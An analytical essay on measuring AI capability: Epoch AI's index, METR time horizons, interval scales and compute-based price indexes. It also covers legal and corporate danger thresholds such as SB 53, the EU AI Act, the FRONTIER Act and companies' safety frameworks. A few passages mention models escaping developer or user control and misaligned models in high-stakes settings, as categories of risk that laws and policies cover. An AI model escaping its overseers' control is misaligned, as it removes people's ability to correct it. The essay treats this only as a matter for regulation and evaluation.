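Zhu's results also indicate how precise the axis is. Predicting an economic score from the average of the other benchmarks gave a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations, or about 7 points on a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. This is accurate enough to tell a leading model from one several years older, but not to tell which of two close rivals is better at a given job.

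The axis also depends on developers continuing to train models broadly. Good general models tend to be good at programming partly because developers train them on it, and this correlation would weaken if more developers built narrow specialists such as DeepSeek Coder.

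## Whether distances on a capability scale mean anything

Claims that AI progress has sped up, or that a new model is an unusually big step, require a scale that puts models in the right order and has meaningful distances between them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* allows such claims for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The slope of a trend has no meaning by itself, but a change in slope indicates that progress has sped up or slowed down.

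Sceptics accept that the index ranks models in the right order, but doubt that the distances between scores mean anything. They argue that the spacing comes from the index's formula, that the tests behind the index change along with the models, and that time horizons have a version of the same problem.

### Where the spacing comes from

The index converts scores into distances using its link function, the S-shaped curve that relates ability and difficulty to an expected score. In the earlier example with models A, B and C, B scored 27% on test Y and C scored 73%, and the curve converted those observed scores into a distance of 2 units.

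Another scale would fit the same scores exactly. A, B and C had capabilities of 0, 2 and 4. Raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each capability and each difficulty, and call the results strengths. The models' strengths are 1, 7.4 and 54.6, test Y's is 20.1, and with slopes of 1 the formula becomes

expected score = model's strength ÷ (model's strength + test's strength)

B's expected score on Y is still 7.4 ÷ 27.5, or 27%, and every other prediction also stays the same, so no score on either test could show which scale is right. If the models came out a year apart, progress is steady on the first scale, but on the second the step from B to C is more than seven times the step from A to B.

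According to *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), one may multiply every value on an interval scale by a positive constant and add another constant, as Epoch AI did to set its two anchors. Raising e to the power of each value is not allowed because it changes which gaps are equal. The paper gives a capability score from item response theory as a hypothetical example of an interval scale for AI. To establish such a scale, someone would have to show that comparisons between systems meet certain conditions, such as consistency across repeated tests.

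The slopes of the tests also affect distances. If test Y had a slope of 2 instead of 1, B and C would be half a unit on either side of Y's difficulty.

| | Test Y has slope 1 | Test Y has slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from A to B | 2 | 2 |
| Gap from B to C | 2 | 1 |
| A's predicted score on Y | 5% | 0.7% |
| C's predicted score on X | 98% | 95% |

The order is the same, but what looked like steady progress now looks like a slowdown. The missing scores could in principle show which slope is right, but the most informative ones are close to 0% or 100%, where tests are least reliable. If Y had 100 questions, for example, A would be expected to get about five right in one case and about one right in the other, and a few lucky guesses or faulty questions could hide the difference.

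Real data contain many more models and tests, which makes the slopes easier to estimate. But the calculation still assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, differing only in position and steepness. It isn't obvious why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should share one shape. A looser method, Mokken scaling, assumes only that more capable models tend to score higher, but it can only rank models, not measure the distances between them.

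### Straight lines, exponential curves and equal steps

The index and time horizons show much the same progress on different scales. Since late 2024, the top score on the index has risen in a nearly straight line, while time horizons have grown exponentially. When the index was launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, that is a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's own estimate of 129.

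Treating minutes as units of capability has odd consequences. METR estimated the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 293 and 719 minutes. By this measure, the 426-minute gain from one update added more capability than all earlier AI progress combined. The latest gain exceeds the previous total whenever a quantity more than doubles. The uncertainty about Opus 4.6 doesn't account for this result, because the previous update also more than doubled the horizon. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists 114 minutes for Opus 4.1 and 289 for Opus 4.5, using METR's earlier figures.

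Counting doublings gives a more plausible picture. Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5, which is about six above GPT-4. There is also reason to expect human working time to grow in multiples, because a problem slightly beyond someone's ability can take them many times as long. METR's staff did some maintenance tasks on its own software about ten times as fast as the outside professionals it paid, but few people would conclude that the staff were ten times as capable.

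But Nguyen and Fithian found that doublings aren't equal steps either. They replaced METR's straight-line link between difficulty and doublings of human time with a flexible curve that could bend but never fall, and fitted it to the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks:

log-odds of success = ability − slope × f(log₂(task length))

Here f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

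To check that the curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Their method did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

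Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into task length. After they shifted and stretched these estimates to fit METR's chart, the two matched almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's published horizons were closer to these estimates than to the horizons Nguyen and Fithian calculated from the flexible curve. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of how able systems are at its tasks than of the length of task they can do.

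The close match supports the exponential trend as a description of METR's results, which Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge. But they warn that tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours could bring another flat stretch, or a steep one. The match also doesn't prove that equal steps on the chart are equal steps in capability, because both calculations use the same S-shaped curve for the chance of success.

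### An index that needs the distances

Distances on a capability scale matter for measuring how fast AI is getting cheaper. AI companies often charge about as much for a new model as for the one it replaces, so the price alone doesn't reflect the improvement. A statistician has to track the price of a given level of capability, which requires knowing how much better the new model is.

If the new model costs the same as the old one but is better by an amount for which sellers usually charge double, the price of a given capability has fallen by half. If we keep the same prices and ranking of models but space the scale differently, we might estimate that sellers usually charge only 41% more for such an improvement, which would make the fall 29%.

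In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the prices of individual models fell by about 7% a year. In the main analysis, the price of a given capability fell by about 40% a year, entirely because the models on sale became more capable.

Ten benchmarks linked older and newer models on this scale. Zhu could check nine of them for signs that they worked differently for models from different years, as they would if newer models had seen the questions in training. Six showed such signs. Zhu rebuilt the scale without those six, and the ranking of 496 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 (1 would mean an identical order). The yearly price falls changed much more:

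| Treatment of uncertain capability estimates | All ten linking tests | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Taken at face value | 59% | 32% |
| Less precise estimates pulled towards an average | 53% | 30% |
| A range of plausible values for each model (main analysis) | 40% | 29% |

The change in the last row, which shows the treatment Zhu had chosen in advance, could be due to chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the changes in the other two rows. The slower fall also doesn't prove that the six tests were contaminated, since models from different years differ in other ways.

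Even so, the result is good evidence that the distances on a scale can change enough to alter an economic conclusion while the order of the models stays almost the same. The usual checks on a capability index, such as whether it ranks models as users or other indexes do, would not have revealed the problem. Zhu's scale passed several checks of that kind, including a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's index.

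### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The sharpest dispute over distances concerns 2024, when AI progress seems to have accelerated. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index rose by 8.3 points per year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points per year afterwards. The estimate is based on 17 record-setting models, and the 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. METR's time horizons also began growing about 40% faster in October 2024.

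In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted eight growth curves to past data and checked how well each predicted later results. For the index, the logarithm of time horizons and a set of mathematics tests, a separate straight line for reasoning models described the data best. That line started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. The broad conclusion held under four ways of preparing the data, including one meant to keep frequent releases from looking like fast progress.

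Sceptics point out that the tests changed at about the same time. Many new benchmarks from 2024 onwards focused on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The newer benchmarks in Epoch AI's index also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as the older ones. The formula is supposed to correct for steeper slopes, but if it corrects too little, it exaggerates recent progress. In the example above, if test Y has a slope of 2 but the calculation uses a slope closer to 1, the true gap of 1 unit between B and C would look like almost 2.

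METR's tasks could produce a similar effect. The shortest are single steps in software work, while longer ones require many steps to go right. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing 20 steps in a row rises from 12% to 36%. Longer tasks may therefore separate models more sharply, but METR fits one slope to each model's results across all lengths. The trend in METR's raw scores steepens at about the point where models have mastered the short tasks. If this effect distorts both measures, their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than it seems.

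The fourth measure in Epoch AI's analysis, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but this doesn't settle the dispute because both sides can explain it. Sceptics would expect a straight line because WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope, so nobody had to join it to a steeper one. Epoch AI's explanation is that WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

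The mathematics measure is more informative because Epoch AI calculated it from individual questions and let their slopes differ widely. Progress still sped up, so badly estimated slopes are less likely to explain the whole acceleration, although the newer questions may have suited reasoning models better.

Epoch AI could test the sceptics' explanation further by recalculating the index with several different curves, or by scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model. If the speed-up disappeared, that would be strong evidence that it wasn't real, but finding it again would be weaker evidence that it was, because every version of the index would still rely on tests that people chose with current models in mind.

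There is fairly good evidence that models began improving faster on mathematics and programming tests when reasoning models arrived. The claim that general capability began growing almost twice as fast is much less certain, because the size of the speed-up depends on how the scale is spaced.

Forecasts require a further assumption about the shape of growth. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) separates models' basic abilities from their reasoning and considers several growth curves for each. An exponential curve keeps rising, while an S-shaped curve eventually levels off, but the two can look much alike before the S-shaped curve reaches its turning point.

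### Building a better scale

A Rasch model is a form of item response theory in which every question has the same slope. Its ability scale has real intervals in one sense, because one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question, whether easy or hard. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a model of this type to METR's data.

On Epoch AI's index, the same gain in score changes a model's odds of success by different amounts on different benchmarks, because the benchmarks have different slopes. With the slopes in Epoch AI's example, a gain of 10 points multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI could build an index from equally steep tests, but it would have to leave out much of its data. Equal slopes alone wouldn't make results comparable between groups such as people and AI models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities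 and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the questions must also work the same way for each group.

Even a perfect Rasch scale would measure only the odds of answering questions correctly. A student who gets 75% in a mathematics exam has three times the odds of answering correctly as one who gets 50% (3 to 1 compared with 1 to 1), but few teachers would call the first student three times as good at mathematics. The problem is much smaller in chess, because winning games is most of what people mean by being good at chess.

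Another approach is to define the unit before any model takes the test. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, does this with sequences that a model has to continue. For example, "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" continues with the next Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. A question's difficulty is

difficulty in bits = length of the shortest description of the pattern + log₂(number of steps to carry it out)

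A fixed language model is used to measure the answer's length in bits, with fewer bits for wording that the model predicts more easily. Each extra bit doubles the work that a systematic search for the answer might need. This gives the scale equal steps and a true zero, and lets the test's designer rate questions that no current model can answer.

In a trial with 12 models, success fell as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. The models' abilities in bits correlated at 0.76 with their scores on Epoch AI's index. These results are encouraging for a new test, but the number of bits depends on which language model is used to measure them. Although bits are well-defined units of search, someone would still have to show that equal gains in finding patterns mean equal gains in other work, such as medicine or law.

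Supporters of capability scales can point out that thermometry also began with imperfect instruments. Liquids expand unevenly, as Mach noticed, and early thermometers had floors and ceilings, as benchmarks do. Mercury freezes at −39°C, and alcohol boils at 78°C. Scientists used these rough thermometers to develop a theory of heat, used the theory to improve the thermometers, and eventually defined temperature without relying on any particular liquid.

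The comparison with thermometers is a good reason to keep measuring AI capability, but it doesn't show that the distances on today's scales are correct. Thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed only mildly, whereas one AI scale shows progress as a straight line and another shows it as an exponential curve. Thermometer makers could also recheck their instruments against the freezing and boiling points of water, while AI benchmarks stop being useful and their replacements are designed around newer models. Most importantly, AI has no accepted theory that could define distances on a capability scale, as thermodynamics did for temperature.

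### What doesn't depend on the spacing

The broad upward trend appears with most reasonable choices of curve, such as the cut-off straight line that Ho and colleagues tried. Replacing index scores with ranks also makes little difference overall, since the two correlate at about 0.97.

But we can't learn much about distances from this robustness. Ranks are clearly a bad measure of how fast AI is improving, because a company could release one large improvement as ten small updates and make the top rank rise ten times as fast. If ranks produce nearly the same chart as the index, we can't conclude from the chart's general appearance that the index's intervals are right.

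Some gaps can be compared using order alone. If models A, B, C and D are in ascending order of capability, the gap from A to D is larger than the gap from B to C on any scale that keeps the order, because the first gap contains the second. So AI has improved more since GPT-4 than it did between two recent releases. But claims of acceleration compare adjacent gaps, such as progress before and after April 2024, and order alone doesn't determine which is larger.

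Many decisions depend only on the order of systems on the scale. A company choosing between two models at the same price wants to know which does its work better, and a hospital with a minimum standard wants to know whether a system meets it. Questions about the speed of progress or the value of an improvement need distances, but people can often ask them in more specific terms. An employer could ask how many more of its invoices a model now processes correctly, rather than how much more capable the model has become. A count of invoices has a true zero and equal steps.

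## Danger defined in law: training compute, size of harm and hazard levels

A legal threshold for danger requires only a ranking of AI systems, because it separates those subject to extra legal duties from those that aren't. Someone still has to decide what to rank the systems by and where to set the threshold, and many campaigners and legislators want governments, rather than AI companies, to make those decisions.

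Supporters of binding standards argue mainly that companies have a conflict of interest. A developer that finds its new model dangerous has to delay it or pay for safeguards, so it has a reason to set its own threshold for danger high. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged US Senate leaders to let the government set binding safety standards, citing whistleblowers and that summer's incidents with AI agents. Such standards would also keep careless companies from undercutting careful ones.

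In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts about 98 statements for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and that will stay useful as AI changes. Training compute is easy to verify, but a threshold based on it goes out of date.

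### How the compute thresholds work

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The standard estimate is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

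6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, from 2024, was about this size. Training such a model takes well over the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, but only 36% of the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |
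| SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |

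California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine one up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion.

None of these laws treats crossing the threshold as proof that a model is dangerous. In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", but its developer can argue that it nevertheless poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. In California, a developer whose model crosses the threshold has reporting and disclosure duties but doesn't need permission to release it.

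### The case for counting, and what the count misses

Developers can calculate the number of operations before training starts, because they have to plan the model's size and how much data and hardware to use. A small company can therefore tell at once that a law based on this number doesn't apply to it. Developers can't test a model's abilities until the model exists.

The count is also hard to dispute because there is a second way to check it. If 16,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 65 days, the total is again about 3.6 × 10^25. A developer that reported a tenth of this would have to account for the other 90% of the operations.

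The most serious weakness of a compute threshold is that a given ability takes less computation to reach every year, as developers find better training methods and data. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, then after two years a model trained with one ninth of the threshold amount would match an earlier model trained with exactly that amount. One ninth of California's threshold is about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU's threshold. After a third year, the same ability would take 3.7 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

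The computation needed to reach a given capability may fall faster. At Ho and colleagues' very uncertain estimate of sixfold a year, it would drop to one thirty-sixth after two years. The price of using a given capability is falling too. If it keeps falling by 40% a year, as in Zhu's main analysis, people will pay about a fifth as much after three years.

Distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, can also keep a capable model under the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens written by the 400-billion-parameter model above. This takes 9 × 10^23 operations. The AI Act's preamble also counts the computation used to produce synthetic training data, which here adds about 4 × 10^24. The total is about half the EU threshold, even though the smaller model learned from one well above it. New York's legislature tried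 to address this problem in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

The thresholds also leave out the compute used to run a finished model. A reasoning model can often solve harder problems if it has longer to work on them, so two users may get very different performance from the same model.

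Participants in Schuett and colleagues' study disagreed about the role of compute thresholds, but widely agreed that they shouldn't be used alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk. This fits how the EU and California use them. Training compute is a poor way to tell which models are safe, but it is a reasonable basis for deciding which developers must examine their models closely.

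### Should the threshold rise or fall?

Efficiency gains can justify either lowering or raising the threshold. If the law is concerned with a particular ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less computation. If the law is meant to catch the most advanced models, whose abilities are least familiar, the threshold should rise as those models grow. The EU's definition suggests the second purpose, because it describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do.

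The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in the US House of Representatives, also has a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting both the original training and any later fine-tuning. A Commerce Department official would have to review the threshold at least every two years, taking better algorithms and hardware into account, but could only raise it.

A rule of this kind keeps the burden off small developers, and by the time they can reproduce an ability, regulators will have had some time to observe its effects in larger companies' models. This works well for abilities that turn out to be harmless, but badly for help with weapons, which may be just as harmful two years later, when many more developers could offer it. A regulator who could only raise the threshold could not bring those developers under the law.

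The bill also considers a developer's size, defining a "large" developer as one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. An earlier draft, from June 2026, covered developers with revenues above $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Revenue is a good guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but not to how dangerous its models are. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on AI development and sold nothing wouldn't meet the revenue threshold in either version.

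### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Laws with compute thresholds also need to specify which dangers developers must look for. SB 53 specifies catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

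New York's legislature first set the casualty threshold at 100, then amended the law to follow California's more closely. The FRONTIER Act uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and adds cyber weapons to the list. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, predicts that how California implements its law will matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

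A definition based on harm doesn't go out of date when training becomes more efficient. But it can't be used to classify a model until someone has predicted what harm the model might cause, and these definitions don't specify how probable that harm must be. A one-in-a-hundred chance of 50 deaths means 10,000 times as many expected deaths as a one-in-a-million chance of 50 deaths. The words "foreseeable and material" presumably exclude very remote chances, but they don't set a cutoff for developers to use.

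The FRONTIER Act partly fills this gap with a second test, which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The principle is sensible but would be hard to apply. A developer would need to compare, for example, faster drug discovery with a small chance of an epidemic, and Schuett and colleagues' participants saw the lack of reliable ways to estimate AI risks as a major difficulty.

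The single-incident rule excludes harm that is large in total but widely spread. If criminals used a model to defraud a million people of $2,000 each in separate scams, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit. The FRONTIER Act also excludes falls in the value of shares, so a stock market crash of any size wouldn't count as property damage.

Under the bill, a model's output also doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if substantially similar information is publicly accessible from a source, such as a library or website, that isn't a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). If foundation models counted as sources, the first company to release a model that explained how to make a weapon would allow every later company to claim the exclusion for similar instructions.

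The FRONTIER Act would define a catastrophe, but it doesn't specify which abilities make a model dangerous. It would leave much of that decision to large developers, who would have to publish the risk thresholds they use and hire outside auditors to check that they comply with their own safety frameworks. Licensed independent organisations would also assess the very largest developers.

Other American proposals from autumn 2026 rely on broader duties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks among senators about a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of some models, though companies could challenge these decisions in court. A duty of care can cover new dangers without a new law, but a developer may not know whether it has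 done enough until a regulator or judge decides. The senators also wanted to override state AI laws, which could remove the thresholds in California and New York.

In October, Senator Maria Cantwell outlined a plan for federal standards covering systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Such models would need to pass an independent audit before release, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports on further-reaching legislation that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

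The problem of definition arises in Britain as well as the United States. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, begins its list of gaps in AI regulation with the need to define harms and acceptable risks.

### Hazard levels borrowed from nuclear safety and biology

Official hazard levels would go further than these definitions by requiring safeguards for each degree of danger. The unsigned proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) would have US government agencies define such levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would include the standards institute NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

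Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants, and check that the safeguards match each model's hazard level. The proposal bases everything else on the hazard scale, because examiners can't enforce requirements that nobody has written. It doesn't define the levels or specify how many there should be.

Publishing the scale would let outsiders judge whether it is reasonable. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the next month that it was still unpublished. China has been more open about grading. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from a national standards committee, includes an appendix of principles for grading AI safety risks.

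The American proposal is modeled partly on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories. The three categories depend on whether an accident could have serious consequences beyond the site, across the site or only close to the source. For most facilities, staff divide the amount of each radioactive material by a published threshold amount and add up the fractions. A building with 50% of the threshold amount of one material and 60% of another has a total of 1.1, which is over the limit of 1.

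This works because physicists know how radioactive material spreads and what dose is harmful, so they can put different materials on one scale of expected damage. AI has no equivalent calculation. If a model is halfway to being useful for a cyberattack and 60% of the way to being useful for a biological weapon, adding those figures doesn't give a meaningful measure of its danger. The proposal covers several kinds of danger, and giving a model a separate level for each would avoid the need to add them.

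Biosafety levels, the proposal's other model, are a closer match. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health publish them jointly. Each of the four levels specifies laboratory practices, equipment and building features. Level 1 is for work with microbes that aren't known to make healthy adults ill, and Level 4 is for agents such as the Ebola virus. The levels form an ordinal scale, which is enough to decide which precautions a laboratory needs.

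Biosafety levels can be assigned before scientists understand a hazard well. When the virus that causes Covid-19 appeared, the CDC advised laboratories to grow it at Level 3 but allowed routine diagnostic tests at Level 2. A government could similarly assign a new AI model a cautious provisional level and relax it as evidence came in.

The Covid example also shows that the same virus can need different precautions depending on what people do with it. Likewise, an AI model might need stronger safeguards when it can run code on the internet than when it only answers questions for a few vetted researchers. A hazard scale that gave each model one permanent level would be simpler than the biosafety system it was copied from. The biosafety guidance is also a weaker precedent for fixed government rules than the proposal suggests, because it is mostly advisory and institutions assess the risks of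 their own experiments. Funding conditions and separate laws on dangerous pathogens do make parts of it binding.

The comparison fails more seriously once a model has been released. A laboratory can lock up a virus sample, and plutonium is hard to make and move. But anyone can copy an open-weight model in a few hours, and its developer can't recall it. New software or a better prompt can also reveal abilities that nobody found when the model received its level. These differences don't make levels useless, but they are reasons to assign them before release and review them often, because a mistake in a model's level may be impossible to correct after release.

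Six months is also a short time to write levels that examiners can apply. Biologists could base theirs on recorded infections and outbreaks, but AI agencies would have to rely much more on tests and predictions. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are probably the easiest place to start, since Epoch AI already had enough cybersecurity tests to build a separate index from them.

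## Danger defined by what a model can do

A safety framework is a developer's policy on which model abilities trigger which safeguards. Laws such as California's SB 53 require large developers to publish one, but mostly leave them to decide which abilities count as dangerous. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. By March 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

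The frameworks treat certain abilities as dangerous unless safeguards match them. A model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would be very dangerous on an open website, but much less so behind filters that reliably blocked such requests. Companies therefore try to describe the worrying abilities before any model has them, which is hard to do precisely, and then test new models for them.

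### Tripwire capabilities

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls an ability of this kind a tripwire. It is the first half of an "if-then commitment": if a model has ability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay the model if necessary. Companies need to decide on these commitments early because some safeguards, such as defences that would stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model, take a long time to build. Until a model reaches the tripwire, the commitment doesn't hold up development.

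To decide which harmful abilities need a tripwire, Karnofsky looked for ones that models might gain fairly soon, that could cause harm by a plausible route, and that would be hard to guard against. They also had to carry a real chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. (California's legal threshold is $1 billion.) Fraud is a weaker candidate because banks might strengthen their defences after the first incidents, before losses grew that large.

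This left six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a non-expert on how to make and release one, and helping a moderately funded state programme make far more destructive ones. Two concern cyberattacks: greatly strengthening the operations of a moderately funded state programme, and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of unknown software flaws. The last two are making mass persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research.

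Karnofsky also wanted each description to suggest a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For the first tripwire, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. Such a test would be slow and expensive, but it would help people design cheaper ones. A cheaper test can check for something that the limit eval requires, and a model that can't do it would probably fail the limit eval too. Passing a cheaper test is much weaker evidence of how the model would do on the limit eval. If a model passed the limit eval, no harder practical test would be left to rule out the dangerous ability, so Karnofsky thinks its developer should assume that the model may well have it.

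### What three companies count as dangerous

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. The table compares these with the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the newest version on Anthropic's policy page in December 2026.

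| Area | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | "Significantly" helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A second threshold covers new weapons | High: gives such people "meaningful" help in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm at a "severe" scale |
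| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or the finding and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does this against many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a "severe" scale |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | High: like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI progress speeds up "substantially", or a model could automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost |

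Many of these thresholds depend on words such as "significantly". Suppose two in every 100 untrained groups could make a weapon with textbooks and a search engine, and four could do so with a model's help. The model has doubled the success rate, but 96 in every 100 groups still fail. It is unclear under the published thresholds whether this is significant help.

Karnofsky raised the problem of vaguely worded thresholds in 2024, when OpenAI's framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" and Google's to "significantly enabling a non-expert". Vague wording matters much more once a model passes the easy tests. It did little harm while models failed them, because those models were far below the threshold on almost any reading.

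Companies also keep some of the details secret. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic admitted that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold for weapons. It kept a confidential list of abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes. A public list might help attackers, but without one, outsiders can't check how Anthropic interprets "significantly".

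The comparison point is clearer. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic compared what people could achieve using a model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. OpenAI used the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A fixed date keeps the standard from drifting. If each new model were compared only with the previous one, small improvements could add up to a great deal of help without any single model crossing the threshold.

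Similar labels can also refer to different standards. If AI progress became three times as fast, plausibly through automation, it would meet Anthropic's test of a doubling but not the fivefold speed-up OpenAI requires for its Critical level.

The largest gap is in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, a model's skill at cyberattacks can hold up its release. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for that skill, although the company has other policies on misuse. Version 2.1 listed cyberattacks only as a subject for continuing study, and version 3.0 dropped them. Williams and Freund found no explanation and suggest Anthropic may have decided that cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the omission odd. In August 2026, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned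 models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic originally organised its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories. In 2023 each level described both a model and the safeguards it needed, but since October 2024 the levels have described only safeguards. ASL-2, which covered all of Anthropic's models until May 2025, was meant to protect models from most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds filters that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and security against criminals, terrorists and most other attackers who lack a state's resources. ASL-4 would have protected models from theft by states, but Anthropic never defined it in detail.

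A single scale of levels did not fit the dangers well. When Anthropic adopted version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level one level in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be close to a threshold in biology and far from one in AI research, since AI systems have uneven abilities.

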